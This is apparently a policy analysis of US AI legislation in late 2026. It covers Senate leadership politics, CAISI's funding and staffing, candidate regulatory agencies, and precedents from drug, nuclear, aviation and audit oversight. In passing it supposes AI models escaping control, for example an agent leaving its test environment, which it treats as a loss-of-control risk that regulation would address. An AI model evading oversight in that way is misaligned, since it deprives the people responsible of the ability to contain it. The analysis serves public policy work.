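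The argument became part of the contest for Senate majority leader when Van Hollen challenged Schumer on 12 November. *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer* (Popli, 2026) reports that he called for mandatory safeguards, liability for harm and changes to the procedures that let bills stall when powerful companies oppose them. "The Senate moves like a glacier," Van Hollen said. His plan also covers electricity prices, export controls and a ban on some recursive self-improvement, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026).

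Schumer's spokesperson told Giella that the leader had worked for months with incoming chairs on "comprehensive legislation" that would be ready for January. Schumer and Van Hollen therefore disagree less about whether to regulate AI than about who can pass a bill. Schumer's record is poor, since he never scheduled a floor vote on the main AI bill that cleared the Commerce Committee in 2024. But Van Hollen's long list is also risky, because each added subject gives another group of senators a reason to object.

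The contest was still open on 23 November. In a public tally that Giella cites, 16 senators supported Schumer, six supported Van Hollen, and three opposed Schumer without naming a choice. About 31 were undecided or had unclear positions. The winner needs 29 votes in the caucus of 56.

In a smaller step, House members Whitesides, Beyer and Moran are launching an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, according to Newsweek. A caucus can't hold formal votes on bills, but this one could help Democratic sponsors find Republican partners.

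### The route to a law

Members will have to reintroduce every unfinished bill after 3 January. The U.S. House of Representatives record shows that the July FRONTIER Act went to two committees, with Energy and Commerce in the lead, and the House would probably refer a new version the same way. Both committees would normally need to approve it before a floor vote, although the speaker can set a deadline for the second. In the Senate, the bill would most likely go to the Commerce Committee.

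Republicans have already supported one piece of such a law. In June the Republican-controlled Science Committee advanced Obernolte's bill to make CAISI permanent in law and authorize its funding, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. That bill would be the easiest place to start, but permanent status alone would not let CAISI demand a model from an unwilling company.

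Mandatory testing for nuclear, biological and cyber threats could attract more Republicans than a law about loss of control. Hawley has already sponsored a mandatory testing program, and Cruz was negotiating a bill on catastrophic risks in September. Limits on state law could also win Republican votes, but would lose Democratic ones. They might not unite Republicans either, because 17 of the party's governors opposed the ten-year moratorium in 2025. A compromise could preempt only state rules that directly conflict with a federal order, such as a state requirement to keep a model running after federal officials have suspended it.

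The March 2026 framework is still Trump's clearest statement of what he would accept. In it, he asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development and not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI. Trahan's revision conflicts with the first request and probably the second, and the SAFE AI Act conflicts with at least the first. In June, Axios reported that the White House was skeptical of any approach that imposed strict requirements on companies.

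His administration has nevertheless accepted government testing and outside auditors as long as they are voluntary. Six companies have promised to hire auditors by 31 December. If they do so without much trouble, it would be harder for him to argue that a law requiring the same of every large developer is a burden. If some miss the deadline, supporters of a binding law will have a good example to cite in January.

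Democrats could also add AI rules to the annual defense bill, which is harder for a president to reject. Trump vetoed the defense bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him within ten days, the only override of his first term. The 2020 bill had wide support in both parties, however, and a future bill with a disputed section on AI might not get the votes needed for an override.

A narrow law that makes CAISI permanent and requires testing for weapons risks therefore has a fair chance of passing in 2027. A law with correction orders, release decisions and a federal floor is much less likely to pass, unless Trump changes his mind or another incident persuades enough Republicans to vote against him.

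## Which federal body should be in charge

CAISI already tests frontier models for the government, so it is the easiest agency to put in charge. But it is small, has no permanent director and no longer publishes its assessments. Bigger agencies have more money and better access to classified information, but fewer people who know how to test AI models. The best arrangement would probably have a Commerce Department office set the rules and do most of the testing, and have the Energy Department and the National Security Agency (NSA) run the classified tests.

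### CAISI's money and staff

CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets $10 million a year, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts this year's funding at about $15 million, because CAISI can also spend half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The UK AI Security Institute has almost six times the $15 million figure, according to Transformer, or about eight times the $10 million figure, according to ABC News. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

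The British institute also has more than three times CAISI's staff. If a specialist costs the government $300,000 a year, including benefits and equipment, $15 million would pay for 50 people and leave nothing for computing.

The June 2026 draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, slightly more than the British institute has. It would also have let CAISI charge fees to verifiers and large developers, and pay experts as much as the vice president earns, a little under $300,000. The bill that the House Science Committee approved in June authorizes only $20 million. Members wanted more, but Transformer reports that a House rule kept them from exceeding the Appropriations Committee's ceiling.

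To see how many models these sums would cover, take Apollo Research's project at OpenAI, which has six people for four months, or two person-years of work. Suppose CAISI assigned a team of that size to each of three dangers: weapons, hacking and loss of control. The six person-years would cost $1.8 million, and another $1.2 million for computing would bring the price to $3 million per model. If CAISI spent half its budget on such tests and the rest on standards, research and foreign models, it could afford:

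| Annual budget | In-depth tests per year |
|---|---|
| $10 million (CAISI's regular funding) | 1 or 2 |
| $15 million (with this year's share of the loan) | 2 or 3 |
| $20 million (House committee bill) | 3 |
| $85 million (roughly the UK institute's budget) | 14 |
| $100 million (June draft) | 16 or 17 |

CAISI has had testing agreements with at least five developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The last three signed new agreements in May, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). If each of the five finished three major models a year, CAISI could examine about one in six of them in depth with its current funding, while $100 million would cover them all. The cost per model could easily be half or twice as much, but even at half the cost, CAISI would miss most of the models with its current funding.

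Speed is a separate problem, because finishing the same work within the 30 days that Trump's June order allows would take 72 people at once for a single model, more than CAISI could employ on its present budget. Outside partners can help a little. For example, the company Scale built a test of chemistry risks called DualChem through a partnership with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

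### CAISI's influence

More money would not fix CAISI's relationship with the White House. In April the administration removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and that the head of CAISI's parent institute has filled in since. Paul Christiano, the center's head of AI safety, has also left, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.

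In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. By contrast, ABC News notes, the federal highway safety agency publishes its crash-test data. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could bring the center more attention and money, but it could also make its staff reluctant to report bad news about a company the president likes.

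CAISI has had little say in important decisions. It apparently tested an Anthropic model days before the government restricted access to the model, but Transformer found that the results hardly affected the decision. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon took its concerns about Anthropic's safety to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing. That month, Senator Budd (2026), a Republican from North Carolina, wrote a letter supporting CAISI's research and copied Bessent, two other cabinet secretaries, the White House chief of staff and the director of the NSA.

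The June draft would have given CAISI's director a place in any White House process on AI policy and a direct line to the National Security Council. But it would also have barred every level of government from using information a company gave CAISI as a basis for regulating that company. Companies share more with such a promise. However, if CAISI found a dangerous flaw with a developer's help, it might not be able to give the evidence to anyone with the power to act on it.

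### The other candidates

**The Department of Energy** is the best place to test for nuclear risks because it runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, War or State departments, partly because the Commerce Department's main job is to promote economic growth. But the Energy Department has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so it would be regulating its own partners.

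**The Department of Homeland Security** would be a sensible place to send urgent warnings about a model, since it already works with likely targets. It also has a role in Gold Eagle, a White House program that coordinates reports of software flaws, according to NDTV's *US AI safety agency head Chris Fall resigns after three months*. But it has no model-testing team comparable to CAISI's, and its cybersecurity agency lost about a third of its staff in 2025.

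**The NSA** has some of the government's best hackers and knows what foreign hackers can do. But it would have a conflict of interest as a regulator because it also uses software flaws to spy. It reportedly used a tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before someone stole the tool and published it. In 2017 attackers used that tool in the WannaCry attack, which locked computers in British hospitals. If the NSA found that a model was unusually good at breaking into networks, it might want to keep that ability for its own use.

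**A new department or commission** could have whatever powers Congress chose to give it, but would take the longest to set up. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened a year after Congress created it in 2010, and it took over staff from existing agencies.

**Licensed private verifiers** could hire quickly and pay what AI companies pay. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea, takes no donations from AI laboratories, but the verifiers would depend on developers' fees unless Congress found another source of funding. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, one of the idea's originators compares verification to a crash test and wants CAISI to decide how much risk is acceptable. The government would therefore still have to make the hardest decision, and it would need its own experts to do so.

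| Body | Technical staff | Access to secrets | Power over developers now | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI or a new Commerce office | Skilled but few | Some | None at CAISI; export controls elsewhere in Commerce | Weak from the White House | CAISI can start at once; a new office would need months |
| Energy | Many scientists, fewer AI testers | Best on nuclear weapons | None specific to AI | Works with AI companies | Hawley and Blumenthal would allow 90 days |
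| Homeland Security | Cyber defenders, few AI testers | Good on threats to infrastructure | Mostly voluntary | President controls it | Fast on incidents, slow on testing |
| NSA | Excellent on hacking | Best on foreign hackers | None | Has its own use for dangerous models | Fast |
| New department or commission | None at first | Depends on the law | Depends on the law | President could fire its leaders | A year or more |
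| Private verifiers | Could pay the most | Would need clearances | None | President can't fire them, but developers may pay them | Must wait for licensing rules |

No single body does well on every criterion. Congress could move CAISI's testers into the new Commerce office that Trahan's plan would create, and require the Energy Department and the NSA to run classified tests at the office's request. The House text of the FRONTIER Act already provides for panels of experts on particular catastrophic risks, but they would only advise on verifiers' licenses.

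### Drug approval

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes a company prove that a drug is safe and effective before selling it. The company must also notify the FDA and wait 30 days before first giving an experimental drug to people, so officials learn of the risk well before the drug can be sold. Requiring a similar notice before a company uses a powerful model internally would close a gap in several of the AI bills.

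Drug companies have paid the FDA fees to review their drugs since 1992, and the fees now cover nearly half of its budget. In return, the agency tries to meet deadlines, usually about ten months for a standard review. Critics say the fees make the FDA too eager to please the industry. Fees would still be a good way to pay for AI testing, provided that Congress fixed the amount and a company couldn't pay less by choosing an easier reviewer.

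The comparison with drug trials fails because criminals deliberately look for weak safeguards, whereas no one is trying to trigger a drug's side effects. Testing a model on a few thousand prompts is therefore less informative than testing a drug on a few thousand patients. Many models would also be replaced before a ten-month review ended.

### Nuclear licensing

Until the 1970s, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. Congress decided that the two jobs conflicted and split the agency in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation, and much of the agency's other work ended up in today's Energy Department. Proposals to have the Commerce or Energy Department regulate AI risk the same conflict, since both departments also promote it.

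The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at power plants, much as Anthropic now gives METR's evaluators access to its offices. The inspectors see daily practice as well as paperwork. But its licensing is slow. NuScale applied for approval of its new small reactor design at the end of 2016 and received it in January 2023.

A reactor is also much easier to regulate than a model. It stays where the company built it, nobody can copy it overnight, and engineers understand fairly well how it could fail.

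### Aviation and delegated inspectors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it lets some of the manufacturer's own employees approve work for it. Boeing's employees did much of this for the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not know. In 2020, Congress tightened the FAA's supervision of employees who approve work for it and gave them more protection from pressure by their employers.

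Private AI verifiers would be more independent than Boeing's employees were, but a regulator would still have to understand their work well enough to notice a mistake. Boeing also won approval for the MAX as a new version of a plane from the 1960s. AI companies modify their models constantly, so the rule for when a modified model needs a new review may matter as much as the original test.

Aviation regulators have decades of records on how often parts fail, which AI regulators lack. The aircraft designs they test also stay mostly the same after entering service, while users can give an AI model new tools the day after its release.

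### Company auditors after Enron

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts and also earned large consulting fees from Enron. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audit firms. Companies still choose and pay their own auditors, but public companies collectively fund the board through fees.

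The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's supervision of private auditors is the closest precedent for licensed AI verifiers, and its record is mixed. In 2024 the board's inspectors found that auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinions in 39% of the audits reviewed. Inspectors deliberately pick risky audits, so the share for all audits is probably lower. The audit firm KPMG also hired several of the board's employees and obtained secret lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, and in 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million penalty. An AI regulator would face the same risk, with far fewer experts to hire from.

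Auditors have a big advantage over AI verifiers because they can rely on detailed accounting rules. With those rules, two accountants can usually agree on whether a company counted its debts correctly, but AI experts may have no agreed way to settle whether a model would try to escape control.

### Unclear statutes after *Loper Bright*

For forty years, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, although Congress can still expressly give an agency the power to define a term.

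Small differences in a bill's wording can determine whether an agency or a court decides what a term means. The FRONTIER Act requires the new under secretary to write criteria for when a change to a model is a "substantial modification", so a court would probably accept any sensible criteria. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control" or clearly require anyone else to define it. If an agent left its test environment for ten minutes and did no harm, a judge might have to decide whether the developer should have reported it. The word "participate" in the Senate text of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill has the same problem.

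Sponsors can fix most of this by adding "as the Secretary defines by rule" in the right places. *Loper Bright* also did not change how courts review agencies' factual findings. Whether a model gives real help with a nerve agent is a question of fact, so judges would still mostly ask whether the agency had good evidence and explained its reasoning.

### Can an AI regulator be independent of the president?

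Congress used to protect some regulators by letting the president fire them only for good cause, such as neglect of duty. The U.S. Supreme Court removed most of that protection in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). President Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, because her service did not fit his priorities. On 29 June the Court ruled 6–3 for Trump and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected the commission's members.

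The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Supreme Court treated writing rules for private parties, deciding cases within the agency and suing in federal court as executive powers. An AI commission that licensed models would almost certainly use at least one of these powers, so the president could fire a commissioner for voting against a company the president favored. On the same day, the Court let members of the Federal Reserve Board keep their protection from being fired without cause because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI commission would lack.

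Congress can still require Senate confirmation, a quorum (a minimum number of members for any decision) or more than a bare majority vote. The Congressional Research Service notes that such rules may also keep an agency from acting quickly, or at all. In 2025 the National Labor Relations Board went most of the year without a quorum after Trump fired one of its members. A president who thought AI risk was a hoax could stop an AI commission the same way. Congress could limit the damage by writing developers' main duties into the statute, so that they would apply even if nobody was running the agency.

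Justice Gorsuch also noted in his concurring opinion that a president would probably veto a bill that took power away from agencies he controls, so Congress might need two-thirds of both chambers to get that power back. This is a good reason to give an AI regulator narrow powers that expire unless Congress renews them.

Testing may be easier to make independent of the president than decision-making. The Court left open the possibility that some offices have no executive power. An office that only tested models and published the results might qualify, especially if it could not force companies to take part. Congress could also put testers in its own Government Accountability Office, whose head serves a 15-year term and whom the president can't fire. The president could ignore the office's reports but could not keep them from the public. Under *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), an official whom Congress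 can remove may not carry out the laws, so the office could report that a model was dangerous but not order it off the market.

### One lead agency or many?

The White House's March 2026 framework would leave AI to existing regulators, as IBM proposed in 2023. The advantage is that these agencies already have inspectors, legal powers and knowledge of their fields. For example, the FDA knows how a bad diagnosis hurts a patient, and bank regulators know how a bad loan model hurts a borrower. The agencies would also judge AI by its effects on people rather than by how much computing power went into it.

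The weakness of relying on sector regulators is that none of them covers a general-purpose model before it has a particular use. The Environmental Protection Agency oversees drinking water, but it has no authority to examine a model from Larkspur, an invented company, even if the model could help shut down a water plant. Its power over the plants is limited too. In 2023 it told states to check water systems' cybersecurity during routine inspections, but three states sued, and the agency withdrew the instruction after an appeals court put it on hold. If a model escaped while its developer was using it for research, no sector regulator would be responsible.

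A lead agency would also make better use of scarce experts. If the government divided 50 model testers among ten regulators, each would have five, fewer than Apollo has at OpenAI alone. Overlap is already a problem. Some officials complained that Trump's June order assigned a new group to do what CAISI was doing, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

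The strongest objection to a lead agency is that it can fail all at once. One White House decision stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. Dividing the work among several federal agencies would be only a little safer, since the same president appoints the people who run nearly all of them. State regulators, testers who work for Congress and outside groups such as METR would offer better protection.

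A lead agency can oversee AI models while sector regulators oversee how the models are used, as long as they share what they learn. For example, a Commerce office could test Larkspur's model and warn the Environmental Protection Agency before the model is released. Congress would have to let the office share what it learned from Larkspur, and the June draft might have prevented that sharing.
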